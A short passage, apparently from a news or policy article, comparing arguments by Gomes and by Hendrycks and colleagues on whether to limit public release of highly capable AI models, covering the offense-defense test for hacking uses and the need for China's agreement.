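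The two sides disagree less about the most dangerous models than the titles of their papers suggest. Gomes accepts that limits on access can reduce real risks when a model has extreme capabilities. Hendrycks and colleagues favour spreading technology widely if it helps defenders more than attackers, and would withhold it only if it favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe. That test can be hard to apply to hacking. A model that finds software flaws may help the makers of a frequently updated browser more than it helps criminals, while endangering a water plant that runs on old software.

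Any limit would also need China's agreement, since Chinese companies publish the strongest open models. If only American developers stopped publishing, terrorists could still download Chinese models. Hendrycks and colleagues think agreement is possible because no government benefits when terrorists acquire such abilities, and they cite how the United States helped Russia secure its uranium after the Cold War. But Russia gave up little by securing its uranium, whereas China would be asking its companies to withhold products that have won them users worldwide.
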